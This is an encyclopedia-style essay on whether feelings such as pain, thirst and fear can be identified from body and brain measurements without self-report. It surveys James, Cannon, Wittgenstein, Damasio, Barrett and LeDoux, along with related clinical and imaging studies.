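# Identifying feelings from body and brain states without self-report

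## Feelings, emotions and the search for a sign other than words

Identifying a feeling without self-report means using measurements of the body or brain to work out whether someone is having a conscious experience, such as pain, thirst or fear, and which one. For example, a wristband may show that a woman waiting silently in a hospital has a racing heart, at 120 beats a minute. She may be afraid of the test result she has come to collect, overjoyed because she has already read it, or angry at the delay. She may also have run up the stairs or have a fever, and feel no emotion.

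Identifying a person's state from her pulse involves three separate questions: whether she feels anything, whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and which emotion it is. Psychologists call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state its valence, and the degree of activation its arousal. Fear and joy can both be high in arousal but differ in valence. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so an instrument that measured valence and arousal perfectly could still fail to tell them apart. An instrument that distinguished fear from anger in waking volunteers would still not show that an unconscious patient feels either one.

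The wristband takes an autonomic measure, a reading of involuntary bodily activity such as heart rate, sweating or skin temperature. The woman's nervous system also tracks her heart, lungs, gut and blood chemistry. This internal sensing is called interoception, and much of it never reaches awareness. People don't feel their liver working, for example. What her heart does, how her brain registers it and what she feels are three different things, and the band records only the first.

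An emotional response is similarly distinct from a feeling. The neurologist Antonio Damasio uses "emotion" for the automatic package of responses (the faster heart, the tightened face, the urge to run) and "feeling" for the conscious experience that may come with it. In *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon (1927) collected cases in which emotion seemed to occur without feeling. Patients with pseudobulbar palsy, a disorder that weakens voluntary control of the face, often have fits of laughing or crying that they cannot stop. One laughed from ten in the morning until two in the afternoon, with few pauses. Such patients can laugh convulsively without feeling amused. Surgical patients in the early stage of ether anaesthesia sobbed, laughed or fought, and said minutes later that they had been unaware of it. The ether cases are weaker evidence than Cannon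 suggested, because a patient who felt terror and then forgot it would say the same thing.

Suppose the woman in the waiting room is afraid. The thought of the test result caused her fear, and her pulse is evidence of it, but we still don't know what the fear consists of. Her heartbeat, once she senses it, might be part of the fear. It might instead help cause the fear, or be a by-product that is useful to an observer. Discovering that frightened people have fast hearts gives us evidence for identifying fear, but doesn't establish which of these possibilities is true.

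In *Brains and Behaviour*, Putnam (1968) has an imagined philosopher make a stronger version of the point. The philosopher argues that even if pain were perfectly correlated with some event in the brain, it would be a confusion to call them the same thing, because the event would have properties, such as an intensity in volts, that make no sense as properties of a feeling. The argument is open to dispute, because two descriptions of a single thing can also sound odd side by side. The dispute hardly matters for detecting pain, since a perfect correlate would serve as well as part of the pain itself, but it is hard to establish that the correlation is perfect.

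### Criteria and markers

In his *Blue Book*, Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a distinction that this problem needs, between a criterion and a symptom. Either can answer the question "How do you know?" His example was angina, in the older sense of a throat infection. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding the bacillus in a patient's blood is the criterion. An inflamed throat is only a symptom, because doctors had to learn from experience that it goes with the bacillus.

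He had led up to the distinction with the example of toothache. People learn the phrase "he has toothache" from behaviour such as a man holding his cheek. Suppose an observer notices that whenever people behave this way, a red patch appears on the cheek. She can now diagnose toothache from the patch. But if someone asks how she knows, she has to go back to the cases in which the patch and the cheek-holding occurred together. Even if the patch has never misled her, it works as a sign only because she had already identified toothache in another way. Likewise, a pattern on a brain scan works as a sign of a feeling only because the feeling had already been identified in another way.

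A scientist could decide to treat the brain pattern as the criterion, but that would not be a discovery. Wittgenstein saw no harm in such decisions, and thought that doctors often use the names of diseases without settling which signs are criteria and which are symptoms. He imagined people who call a decayed tooth that does not hurt an "unconscious toothache". The phrase is harmless as long as everyone remembers that it describes the state of a tooth. Similarly, someone who defines pain as a certain pattern of neural activity will count anyone with that pattern as being in pain, even a person who feels no pain.

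In measurement, a criterion is a measurable condition that settles whether a feeling is present, and a marker is a measurable sign that makes the feeling more likely without settling the matter. Some of Wittgenstein's readers use "criterion" less strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, Crispin Wright holds that later evidence can overturn a judgement based on perfectly good criteria. John McDowell holds that it cannot, because a man who fakes pain never satisfied the criterion, however convincing he looked. On McDowell's view, a satisfied criterion still settles the matter, but anyone building an instrument would need some way to tell it from an imitation.

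There may also be a way to justify a measure of feelings that Wittgenstein's pair of terms leaves out. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued in 1965 that scientists can detect unobservable particles without relying on a definition or a count of past cases. Scientists accept the particle because the theory that includes it is simple, plausible and good at prediction. If feelings are like that, a measure of them could be justified as part of a successful theory of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that a pain is more than something posited to explain behaviour, because somebody feels it.

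### When reports fail

The most natural criterion to try is what the person says. McCaffrey and Pasero proposed roughly this in 1999, in a definition that *Addressing Pain for a Proper Rehabilitation Process* reproduces. They defined pain as "whatever the experiencing person says it is", existing whenever the person says it does. Aydede (2019), in *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, recalls the narrow biomedical view that patients with chronic pain and no identifiable bodily cause must have made it up. Taking patients at their word protects them from being treated this way, which is a good reason to use the definition in a clinic. However, it fails as a criterion in several kinds of case.

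The plainest case is the subject who cannot speak. In 1979 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defined pain partly by how people describe it, and added a note that each individual learns the word through injuries in early life. Canepa, Raffini and Ramenghi (2024), in *Terminology matters*, find that note hard or even impossible to apply to fetuses and newborns. The IASP dropped the word "described" when it revised the definition in 2020. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Definition of Pain Updated for First Time in Four Decades*, that word left out non-verbal ways of showing pain, though Aydede doubted that the old wording really excluded anyone. In its notes, the IASP now states that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or an animal, and that nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. The second point distinguishes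 pain from nociception, the nervous system's detection of actual or threatened tissue damage. Clinicians should therefore respect a report of pain, and should not treat nerve activity as a substitute when there is no report.

People who can speak sometimes misjudge their own state. In *William James's theory of emotion*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett recalls a coffee date at which she mistook the early symptoms of flu for attraction to the man she was with. It is not quite clear what she got wrong. By her own account, she built a real feeling of attraction out of a flushed face and other bodily changes, so she was wrong about the cause, but a report that she felt attracted would have been true. Someone who thinks she felt only the flu would call that report false. *The varieties of emotional experience* (1994), a review of research on emotion, discusses the wider pattern behind such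 stories, in which people's reported feelings disagree with the reactions of their internal organs. The disagreement alone does not show which is misleading.

People sometimes misreport their feelings on purpose. A footballer who wants to stay on the pitch denies that his ankle hurts, and a claimant in an injury case may have reasons to exaggerate. A bodily measure seems most useful in these cases, because involuntary responses are harder to fake than words. But to build one, researchers first need cases in which someone knew by other means what the person felt.

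Self-report can also fail because a person can learn the words without ever having had the state. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. At four she broke a bone in her foot, and because she did not react as children with fractures do, doctors took it for a skin infection and did not X-ray it for weeks. By five she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. She gets upset at the sight of blood, yet does not respond normally to painful events. A child like this could easily learn to say "it hurts" whenever she sees a wound, and most listeners would believe her. *Case Report* describes a 37-year-old woman with the same kind of insensitivity, who had heard people talk about pain for decades before she had any reason to apply the word to herself. After childbirth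 she developed symptoms that she now readily describes as pain, and her doctors accept the description.

### James's theory and Cannon's objections

When words fail in these ways, one theory of emotion gives a principled reason to look to the body instead. In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), the psychologist William James argued that the sight of a bear sets off bodily changes directly, and that the emotion is our feeling of those changes as they happen. In his view we are afraid because we tremble, whereas common sense has it that we see the bear, feel frightened and then run. He limited the claim to what he called the standard emotions, those with a distinct bodily expression such as fear, anger and grief, and set aside milder pleasures like solving a problem or hearing a chord. The Danish physician Carl Lange published a narrower version in 1885, based on changes in the blood vessels, and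 the two together became known as the James-Lange theory.

James called a thought experiment the "vital point" of the theory. He imagined a strong emotion, then removed from it every feeling of its bodily symptoms. When he took away the feelings of fear's pounding heart, shallow breath, trembling lips, weak limbs and gooseflesh, he found that only a cold intellectual perception remained. Rage without the flushed face and clenched teeth became a calm judgment that somebody deserves punishment. He concluded that the emotion consists of bodily feelings.

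James admitted that some people who tried the exercise disagreed with him, and his only evidence was introspection, which is a kind of self-report. Even if nothing emotional survives the subtraction, this shows only that bodily feelings are necessary for emotion, and something else may be too. James also subtracted *felt* symptoms, whereas a wristband measures symptoms whether or not anyone feels them. Getting from his theory to a working instrument requires two more claims, that people feel every bodily change the moment it occurs, acutely or obscurely, and that each emotion has its own bodily pattern. James asserted the first outright. On the second, he thought the organs' activities could combine in so many ways that every shade of emotion might have a unique pattern, but he called this only "abstractly possible". *Feelings and the body*, a review of his influence, links the theory to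 the later hypothesis of autonomic specificity, which holds that different emotions produce different patterns of autonomic activity.

James also said that a patient with no bodily sensation who still had strong emotions would refute his theory. A German physician, Strümpell, had published a case that came close. A shoemaker's apprentice of 15 had lost all sensation, inside and out, except in one eye and one ear. The boy still showed shame when he soiled his bed, and grief at the sight of a favourite dish that he could no longer taste. Strümpell told James in a letter that he had seen anger and fear in him too. Although James had made the body the substance of emotion, he did not accept these outward signs as proof of a feeling. He replied that Strümpell had never asked the boy what he felt, and that doctors should question the next such patient directly. If that patient recognised the same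 moods that he had known before his illness, that would refute the theory.

Cannon, writing four decades later with new physiological results, raised five objections:

1. Dogs and cats went on showing anger and fear after surgeons had cut the nerves through which their internal organs take part in strong emotion.
2. The same internal changes, such as a fast heart and a release of adrenaline, occur in fear and in rage, and also in fever, cold and low blood sugar.
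3. The internal organs are relatively insensitive, and surgeons can cut or burn the gut of a waking patient without causing discomfort.
4. Smooth muscle and glands respond too slowly to explain emotional reactions to pictures, which often come within 0.8 seconds.
5. An injection of adrenaline produces many of the bodily changes of strong emotion, usually without the emotion.

The overlap between fear, rage and fever is an objection about specificity, or whether the body's state could reveal *which* emotion a person has. The severed nerves, the insensitive gut and the slow glands concern bodily feedback, or whether signals from the organs produce the feeling at all. The adrenaline injections bear on both. The physician Gregorio Marañón, whose study Cannon relied on, found that his subjects noticed palpitations, trembling and a dry mouth. Some said they felt "as if afraid", others "as if awaiting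 a great joy", and they reported this calmly. So the bodily changes were not enough to produce an emotion, and the same drug reminded different people of opposite emotions. A smaller number developed a real emotion, usually sorrow, in some cases only after Marañón had talked with them about their sick children or dead parents.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Cannon's figures for the delay before smooth muscle responds range from 0.25 seconds in the cat to 0.85 in the dog, and glands take from seconds to minutes. With the fastest figure, feedback could still arrive within 0.8 seconds, even after adding the time for nerve impulses to travel out and back, and Cannon noted that the heart is made of a different kind of muscle. The argument from speed also assumes that the body has to change first. Damasio and Damasio (2006), in *Minding the body*, drop this assumption and revise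 James's theory so that the brain can simulate a bodily state that has not occurred.

One of the operated cats hissed, growled and bared its teeth at a barking dog, showing every usual sign of rage except raised fur. Cannon conceded that nobody had any real basis for saying whether such an animal felt angry. But he argued that, on James's theory, the animals should have lost most of the feeling, and yet they behaved as angrily as ever. This counts against James only if angry behaviour is a sign of felt anger, and Cannon's own laughing patients are evidence that people can display an emotion without feeling it.

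## Damasio's view: feelings are experiences of the body's state

Damasio keeps James's central idea, that an emotional feeling is the experience of a changed body, and extends it beyond James's standard emotions. In *The nature of feelings*, Damasio and Carvalho (2013) define feelings as mental experiences of body states, and count hunger, thirst, pain and well-being as feelings alongside fear and gratitude. If they are right, anyone trying to detect a feeling should start with the parts of the nervous system that track the body's state.

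### From the bear to the fear

When a hiker sees James's bear, her visual system builds a neural map of it, a pattern of activity that represents its shape, colour and position. In Damasio's sense this is not yet a feeling, because sight represents the world outside the body and, he thinks, has no pleasantness or unpleasantness of its own.

The sight of the bear triggers what Damasio and Carvalho call an action programme, an innate set of responses that needs no deliberation. The hiker's heart and breathing speed up, her glands release adrenaline and cortisol, her blood flow shifts, her sensitivity to pain drops, her face takes on a fearful expression and her attention fixes on the bear. Damasio calls this response the emotion of fear, and she may not feel anything yet. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, helps to trigger the programme, but it doesn't appear to contain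 a map of the body, so Damasio and Carvalho doubt that it generates feelings directly.

Signals about the changed body then reach the brain by several routes. Thin nerve fibres from almost every tissue carry signals about temperature, injury, blood flow and acidity to a layer of the spinal cord called lamina I. The vagus nerve runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the nucleus tractus solitarius, a cluster of neurons in the lower brainstem. A neighbouring cluster, the area postrema, can detect chemical changes in the blood directly because it lacks the barrier that separates most of the brain from the bloodstream.

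These signals come together higher up the brainstem, in the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey. According to Damasio and Carvalho, this is the lowest level at which the brain can assemble a single map of the whole body, and probably where feeling begins. The signals continue through the thalamus, in the middle of the brain, to the insula, a fold of cortex inside the side of each hemisphere. The insula and two somatosensory areas of the cortex, SI and SII, map the body again in finer detail. The hiker feels afraid when she consciously experiences the state these maps represent.

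Damasio calls the route from the brain to the body and back the body loop. He also proposes a shortcut, the as-if body loop, in which the brain simulates the bodily change. In the body loop, the brain can alter what it is perceiving. In *Looking for Spinoza* (2003), Damasio contrasts this with looking at Picasso's *Guernica*, which stays the same however long a visitor stares at it. A brain that registers a racing heart can slow the heart down, speed it up or block some of the signals coming from it. So the hiker's fear is a series of changing perceptions.

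This gives Damasio an answer to two of Cannon's objections. The first was that the internal organs are too slow. Damasio agrees that changing the body and mapping the change takes time, but he argues that feeling takes time too, commonly two to twenty seconds, so the hiker can jump back before she feels afraid. The second was that animals still showed anger after surgery. Damasio and Damasio stress that the brain also receives signals from the muscles and from chemicals in the blood, and Cannon's snarling cat still had both routes.

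The account also explains why feelings are pleasant or unpleasant. A body's states are good or bad for it depending on how close they are to the conditions it needs to stay alive. If thirst is the experience of a body short of water, it makes sense that thirst is unpleasant and drinking is a relief. Nautilus' *I Feel Therefore I Am* compares feelings to an exam grade for how well an organism is managing to live. Damasio and Carvalho hypothesize that this is also why feelings evolved, since an animal that feels a problem has to attend to it and learns what caused it. This evolutionary claim is less secure, because a neural map might direct attention and drive learning without anyone feeling anything.

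### From decisions to homeostasis

Damasio developed this version of the theory in stages. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he tried to explain how people make decisions in uncertain social situations. He argued that good reasoning requires knowledge of one's own body as well as of the world, and he counted emotion and feeling, along with drives and instincts, among the mechanisms that regulate life. In 2003 he called the insula the pivotal region for feeling, partly because the neuroanatomist A. D. Craig had traced nerve pathways to it from the body's interior. In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), he added "primordial feelings", a basic sense of one's own living body that underlies all other feelings. By 2013 he and Carvalho thought that the brainstem was the most important region for feeling and that the insula mainly refined feelings that had started lower down.

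His typical example changed as well. The later theory starts from homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being, which reflect the regulation of life. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), an interview about his book *Natural Intelligence and the Logic of Consciousness*, Damasio says that consciousness itself comes out of these feelings. He recalls Francis Crick telling him that consciousness must come from the cerebral cortex because the cortex is the most distinguished part of biology. Damasio disagrees, and thinks consciousness has humbler origins in the body's upkeep. In the book he argues that bacteria and plants sense things and regulate themselves but do not feel, because they have no nervous system in which to represent their own state.

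Homeostatic feelings such as thirst look easier to detect with an instrument than fear, but a blood test detects only the need for water, which a person may or may not feel. Fear has no equally simple measure, because a bear that terrifies a hiker may amuse her behind glass at a zoo. Thirst starts when the brain detects that the blood has become too concentrated, and a laboratory can measure that concentration. But a dehydrated patient under general anaesthesia also has concentrated blood, and presumably feels no thirst.

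Carvalho and Damasio (2021), in *Interoception and the origin of feelings*, try to explain how regulation leads to experience by looking at the nerves. Most of the fibres that carry interoceptive signals have little or no myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates many nerve fibres and speeds up their signals. In 2013 the two researchers had suggested that such fibres are suited to carrying these signals because chemicals can act on them along their whole length, and neighbouring fibres can influence each other through the fluid between them, a process called ephaptic transmission. In the 2021 paper they argue that unusual traits of the interoceptive system and its direct contact with the rest of the body, both of which they say the outward-facing senses lack, plausibly explain why feelings are conscious.

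The contrast with the other senses is less sharp than this suggests. The 2013 paper lists the olfactory nerve among the places where ephaptic transmission is thought to occur, yet it classes smell as an outward-facing sense. Activity in bare fibres is also not enough for feeling, since a surgeon's incision activates them in an anaesthetised patient who feels nothing.

### Scanning remembered emotions

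*Subcortical and cortical brain activity during the feeling of self-generated emotions* (Damasio, Grabowski, Bechara and colleagues, 2000) tested the researchers' prediction that feeling an emotion would engage brain regions that map or regulate the body, including the insula, SII, the cingulate cortex, the hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem. They asked 41 healthy volunteers to relive personal episodes of sadness, happiness, anger or fear. They measured blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer. More blood flow usually means more neural activity.

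*Neuroscientists map physiology of feelings*, a report on the study by the medical-imaging news site AuntMinnie, describes the procedure. Each volunteer had six injections of tracer, two for each emotion they relived and two for a neutral memory of the start of an ordinary day. The researchers then subtracted the activity during the neutral memory from the activity during the emotional one.

To time the scans, the researchers had to know when a volunteer was feeling the emotion. In *Looking for Spinoza*, Damasio explains that volunteers made a small hand movement when the feeling began, and that the team collected brain data only after this signal. According to AuntMinnie, the team injected the tracer within five seconds. The journalist Bower, in *Brains generate a body of feeling*, writes instead that physiological measures such as large changes in heart rate established the onset. Damasio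 ran the study, so he is the better authority. The difference matters because a hand movement that means "I feel it now" is a self-report without words. The study shows what the brain does when people report a feeling, so it cannot show that a scan would detect the feeling without the report.

Activity in the body-sensing regions did change, and the changes differed between emotions. Happiness raised activity in the right SII and right posterior cingulate cortex, for example, while sadness lowered it in both. The hypothalamus was more active in happiness, sadness and anger, but less active in fear. The researchers called such differences "the critical reason why each emotion feels different". The amygdala, which earlier studies had linked to fear and anger, was not very active. The researchers suggested that the amygdala works mainly while an emotion is starting, before their scans began,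 or that it matters less for remembered emotions than for fresh ones.

These results fit Damasio's theory, but they also fit several others. He counted either a rise or a fall in activity as support, so his prediction was fairly easy to satisfy. Some of the regions control the body as well as monitor it, so part of the activity may have been driving the volunteers' hearts. Any brain that monitors the body will register a racing heart, whether or not fear consists of registering it.

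The team also noticed that the volunteers' skin conductance, which rises with sweating, always changed before the hand signal. They had not planned to study this. Damasio takes it as further evidence that the emotion comes first and the feeling follows, as his theory predicts. But the signal would come last even if the feeling and the sweating began together, because a volunteer has to notice the feeling, decide that it is strong enough to count and then move a hand. The effort of calling up a painful memory may also make people sweat. Even if the feeling does follow the sweating, the memory might produce them by separate routes, the sweating quickly and the feeling slowly.

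A drug experiment that Damasio cites comes closer to testing cause and effect. Kenneth Casey scanned people's brains while their hands were in ice-cold water and while a harmless vibration stimulated the hand. The painful cold changed activity in the insula and SII, whereas the vibration activated SI. Casey's team then gave the participants fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, and scanned them again. The drug reduced the pain and the activity in the insula and SII, but not the sensation of vibration or the activity in SI. So activity in the insula and SII varied with the pain rather than with touch in general. But fentanyl may have relieved the pain elsewhere in the nervous system, and the insula may have become less active as a result.

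### Feeling without an insula, and perhaps without a cortex

By 2013, some researchers had gone further than Damasio did in 2003 and proposed that the insula was the sole source of feeling in the human brain. If so, destroying it should abolish feelings. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, tested this in a patient who had lost the insula on both sides to herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. The patient still felt pain, pleasure, itch, tickle, hunger, thirst and a full bladder, as well as happiness, sadness, irritation and compassion. Damasio and Carvalho add that feelings seem to dominate the mental lives of patients with this damage, whose main concern is immediate comfort.

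This evidence depends largely on the patient's reports. An observer can see a patient scratch or smile, but only the patient's own words can distinguish an itch from a tickle, or apprehension from irritation. If we accept these reports, insula activity can't be a criterion of feeling, because a brain-scan test that required it would wrongly classify this patient as having no feelings.

The insula may still matter to feeling. In 1988 Berthier and colleagues described six people who had had a stroke affecting the insula on one side. When tested soon afterwards, they had pain asymbolia, meaning that they felt the sensation of pain without the usual distress. Damage on one side can also make people worse at telling one temperature or painful stimulus from another. In the encephalitis patient, other parts of the brain may have taken over some of the insula's functions. SI and SII, which also map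 the body, survive in some of the patients with insula damage. People with damage to SI and SII also show clear signs of feeling, but the damage was incomplete in the cases that Damasio and Carvalho describe.

To show that the brainstem can produce feelings by itself, researchers would need someone who had lost all of these cortical maps at once. Children born without most of the cortex come closest. Damasio and Carvalho cite work on them by Bjorn Merker and by Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne, and write that the children's behaviour is compatible with feeling. This evidence is only behavioural. If such a child smiles when her father picks her up, the smile may express pleasure, or it may be an emotional response without a feeling, like the laughter of Cannon's patients with pseudobulbar palsy. Damasio's own distinction between emotion and feeling makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. If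 some of her cortex has survived, it might also contribute to whatever she feels.

Underestimating these children's awareness is also a risk. Shewmon and his colleagues described their supposed vegetative state as a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A child whom everyone assumes to be unaware may get little of the attention and stimulation that would let her show otherwise.

Animal experiments provide slightly better evidence. Mammals without a cortex still behave in coherent, goal-directed ways. When researchers electrically stimulate certain brainstem sites, animals show emotional behaviour, and they will also learn a task or work a switch to turn the current on or off. This is stronger evidence of feeling than a snarl, because the animal uses the effect of the current to guide what it does next. Brainstem stimulation can also cause emotions in people, who can describe the feelings that follow.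 In one published case, it caused a sudden, temporary depression. But in a person with an intact cortex, the stimulation may only start the process that produces the feeling, and the cortex may be needed to complete it.

The Damasios' firmest conclusion in *Pain and other feelings in humans and animals* is that human feelings do not depend exclusively on the cortex. The insula patient and the children make this plausible, though neither case shows that a brainstem is enough for feeling.

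### Brainstem damage and wakefulness

Damage to the back half of the upper brainstem can cause coma or a vegetative state, while damage to the front half can cause locked-in syndrome, in which patients are almost completely paralysed but remain conscious and still have feelings. The back half contains the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey, where the brain first maps the whole body. It also contains the deep layers of the superior colliculus, where Damasio and Carvalho think the brain may first combine information about the body with information from sight and hearing. Patients who lose these maps therefore seem to lose all feeling, while patients with similar-sized injuries nearby may not.

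This comparison uses different evidence for each group of patients. Many locked-in patients can report their feelings by answering questions with eye movements. Doctors judge that patients in a coma or vegetative state feel nothing because these patients do not respond.

The larger difficulty is that the back half of the upper brainstem also contains the reticular formation and other groups of neurons that keep the brain awake. An injury there might therefore abolish feeling by shutting down the rest of the brain, even if feelings are produced elsewhere.

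Wakefulness in the ordinary sense can't be the whole explanation, though. Unlike patients in a coma, those in a vegetative state open their eyes and have periods of sleeping and waking, yet they show no sign of awareness. If they feel nothing, they have lost something besides wakefulness. This supports Damasio's view a little, but what they have lost need not be a body map. The damaged region might be needed to activate the cortex enough for any conscious experience, whether of the outside world or the body.

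Damasio replies that consciousness and the mapping of the body are not separate. In the Nautilus interview, he says that he and his colleagues have studied numerous patients who had completely lost consciousness, and that all of them had brainstem damage. Large injuries to the cortex also impair consciousness, he says, but not in the same way. He agrees with the interviewer that the brainstem is essential because it processes signals from the rest of the body. In his view, these signals give a person the sense of being one individual in one body, and consciousness is knowing that one is such an individual. He made a similar argument in 2003, writing that some of the steps that produce a feeling also produce the self.

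If Damasio is right, body mapping and consciousness should fail together, as they seem to in these patients. But they would also fail together if the brainstem only kept the cortex running, so these cases can't distinguish between the two explanations. A patient who had lost the body-mapping nuclei but whose arousal systems still worked would be more informative. If she could sincerely say that she was afraid of a bear, that would be strong evidence against Damasio's account of feeling. If she could describe the bear but no longer felt anything, that would strongly support the account, but it would also be a counterexample to his larger claim that all consciousness comes from feelings. Such a patient would be very hard to find because the parabrachial nucleus, the periaqueductal grey and the reticular formation are closely interconnected.

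### Could a body map be a criterion?

On Damasio's account, what a person feels depends on the brain's map of the body, even when that map is wrong. If he is right, an instrument can't identify feelings from changes in the body alone. For example, the periaqueductal grey can block signals of injury before they reach the brain's body maps, so someone running from a predator may not feel its bite.

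A brain map of the body's state is not enough to produce a feeling. Damasio and Carvalho point out that the brain can detect and correct many disturbances, including changes in heart rate and hormone levels, without conscious experience. They think body maps may have evolved before feelings did. Something must therefore distinguish the maps that people feel from the ones they don't.

In 2003 Damasio set out four requirements for feeling. The organism must have a nervous system. That system must map the body and turn its maps into mental images. The organism must be conscious. And its brain must itself produce, through emotions and appetites, the bodily states it maps. The consciousness requirement makes the list hard to use in doubtful cases. A doctor who wants to know whether a silent patient is in pain would first have to establish that the patient is conscious, which may be what she is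 unsure about.

Damasio and Carvalho make a more measurable suggestion in their 2013 paper. They write that the further conditions for feeling "have not been fully identified", but probably include wakefulness and the intensity of what the brain is mapping. They suggest that a slight disturbance in the body activates few nerve fibres and needs little or no correction, while a moderate one activates more and the brain corrects it automatically. A major one would activate so many that the person feels it and can decide what to do.

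To find the level of activity at which feeling begins, a researcher would have to ask people when they started to feel something. She would also find exceptions, since people feel a disturbance as trivial as a mild itch at once but often feel nothing when their blood pressure is dangerously high.

Damasio and Carvalho describe feelings as accessible only to the organism that has them, and they don't claim to have a criterion for identifying feelings. Their account does provide markers, such as strong activity in the brain's body maps, which makes a feeling more likely in someone who is awake. Nobody has established how much more likely, or how to interpret the same activity in someone who cannot answer questions.

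## Rival views of what a measurement can show

Researchers who disagree about what fear is would look for the waiting woman's fear in different places. Damasio would look in her brain's maps of her body. Barrett would want to know how the woman interprets her racing heart. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who has long studied how animals respond to threats, would ask her how she feels. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp would have looked at circuits deep in the brain that people share with other mammals. David Anderson, who studies flies and mice, and Ralph Adolphs, who studies people, would look for a brain state that drives many of her responses at once, but would not claim that finding it shows she feels afraid.

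### Barrett: fear as a varied population

Barrett and Westlin (2021), in *Emotion Measurement*, distinguish the category of anger from its instances, the particular occasions when someone is angry. An angry man may scream on one occasion, leave the room on another, and make a joke on a third. In Barrett's view, these instances need not share any bodily state or brain circuit, and people group them together because they serve a similar purpose in the circumstances.

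The psychologist Larry Barsalou described other categories that work this way. Things that fly, for example, include hot-air balloons and darts, which have almost nothing physical in common. Someone planning a journey might list aeroplanes, helicopters and hot-air balloons, while someone at play might list kites, Frisbees and darts.

According to Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, as summarised in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026), the brain produces an instance of emotion by using concepts learned from experience and from other people to make sense of sensations from the body and the outside world. On this view, the brain of the woman in the waiting room combines her racing heart and a general unpleasantness with what she knows about test results, and she experiences fear. If she had been thinking about the queue, the same heartbeat could have become part of anger at the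 delay.

Many researchers expect each emotion to have a bodily fingerprint, a fixed pattern that underlies every instance of it. They accept that fear varies, but attribute the variation to noise or to people's efforts to control themselves. Barrett doubts that such patterns exist. She borrows Darwin's idea of a species as a population of differing individuals, whose average member need not exist. The average heart rate in fear might likewise match no actual instance of fear. Her theory predicts no fixed pattern because what the body does depends on the situation. A frightened hiker running from a bear needs much more blood in her legs than a frightened patient sitting in a chair.

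Barrett and Westlin hold that a description of an emotional instance must include its valence and arousal, which researchers should measure on a continuous scale, but that these never describe it fully. Critics often miss this second point and object that two dimensions can't separate fear from anger, which Barrett and Westlin accept. Valence and arousal are also features of every conscious state, including thoughts and memories, so a rating of "unpleasant" does not show that someone is having an emotion. Barrett does not expect unpleasantness to have a single bodily sign. The most direct way to measure it is to ask people to rate it.

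In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020), Hoemann, Khan and colleagues, including Barrett, looked for fingerprints in daily life. Fifty-two volunteers wore heart and motion sensors for eight hours a day on about 14 days. A phone prompted them whenever the interval between their heartbeats changed by more than roughly 167 milliseconds over eight seconds, provided they had not just moved. The volunteers then rated their valence and arousal and described their feeling in their own words. For the 46 volunteers with enough clean data, a computer grouped each person's events by six measures of heart activity, without using the words or ratings.

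The computer found between three and eight recurring patterns per person. Volunteers used 37 different words on average, and a typical word appeared in two of the person's patterns. One volunteer had four patterns and used "tired", "calm", "uncomfortable" and "bored" for many events in each. Within a single pattern, valence ratings typically spanned about 46 points on a 100-point scale, and arousal ratings about 47.

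This is good evidence against a simple fingerprint in the heart, and it suggests that the wristband could not show even whether the woman's state was pleasant. It is weaker evidence against fingerprints in general, because the team measured only the heart and circulation, and many of the events were as mild as boredom. Grouping heartbeats by overall similarity might also miss a small difference between fear and anger that a decoder, a model trained on labelled examples, would find. Hoemann and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found wide bodily variation within each emotion.

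Barrett and Westlin allow that a pattern may be highly reliable for one person in one kind of situation. Someone who recorded this woman on many hospital visits, and asked her each time what she felt, might learn to recognise her waiting-room fear. But the recording would not capture how she interprets her situation, which on Barrett's account is what makes her state one of fear.

### LeDoux: defence and conscious fear

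LeDoux used to describe the amygdala as part of a "fear system". According to *Understanding Emotions* (2021), he now considers the phrase a mistake because "fear" means the conscious feeling. In *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, LeDoux and Pine (2016) use "fear" only for that feeling, and "defensive" for the circuits and behaviour involved in detecting and responding to threats. They argue that the defensive circuits are mostly below the cortex and work largely without consciousness, while a second, mainly cortical system produces the feeling.

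The evidence for separating felt fear from the brain and body's responses to threat consists of cases in which they do not match. People's reports of fear agree poorly with their behaviour and physiology. Threatening pictures that people do not consciously see still activate the amygdala and cause bodily reactions, though the viewers report no fear. The same thing happens in blindsight, in which damage to the visual cortex leaves patients unaware of objects that their brains still respond to. People with amygdala damage can still feel fear.

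The poor agreement is the least persuasive of these findings. One circuit could drive both the pulse and the feeling, but pulse and reported feelings would still match poorly if people described their feelings carelessly or had just climbed the stairs. The unseen pictures are better evidence, because viewers' bodies react even when they report no fear. Concluding that the viewers felt no fear, however, assumes that they would have noticed and reported a faint fear.

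LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, base their account of feelings on higher-order theories, in which a mental state is conscious only if the brain also represents that state. In their example, there is a snake at your feet. The visual cortex represents the snake, and memory adds that snakes can hurt people. The brain holds this combined representation in working memory, but you are not yet conscious of it. When the brain represents that representation, you become aware that something dangerous is present. If the brain also draws on your knowledge of yourself, you become aware that you are in danger.

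LeDoux and Brown hold that emotion requires a self ("no you, no emotion"). But being aware that you yourself are looking at a snake is still not fear, since you could be just as aware that you were looking at a pencil. The difference comes from the defensive circuits, which raise arousal throughout the brain, change the state of the body and redirect attention while the cortex is identifying the snake. These changes alter what the cortical system is processing, and the result is a feeling of fear.

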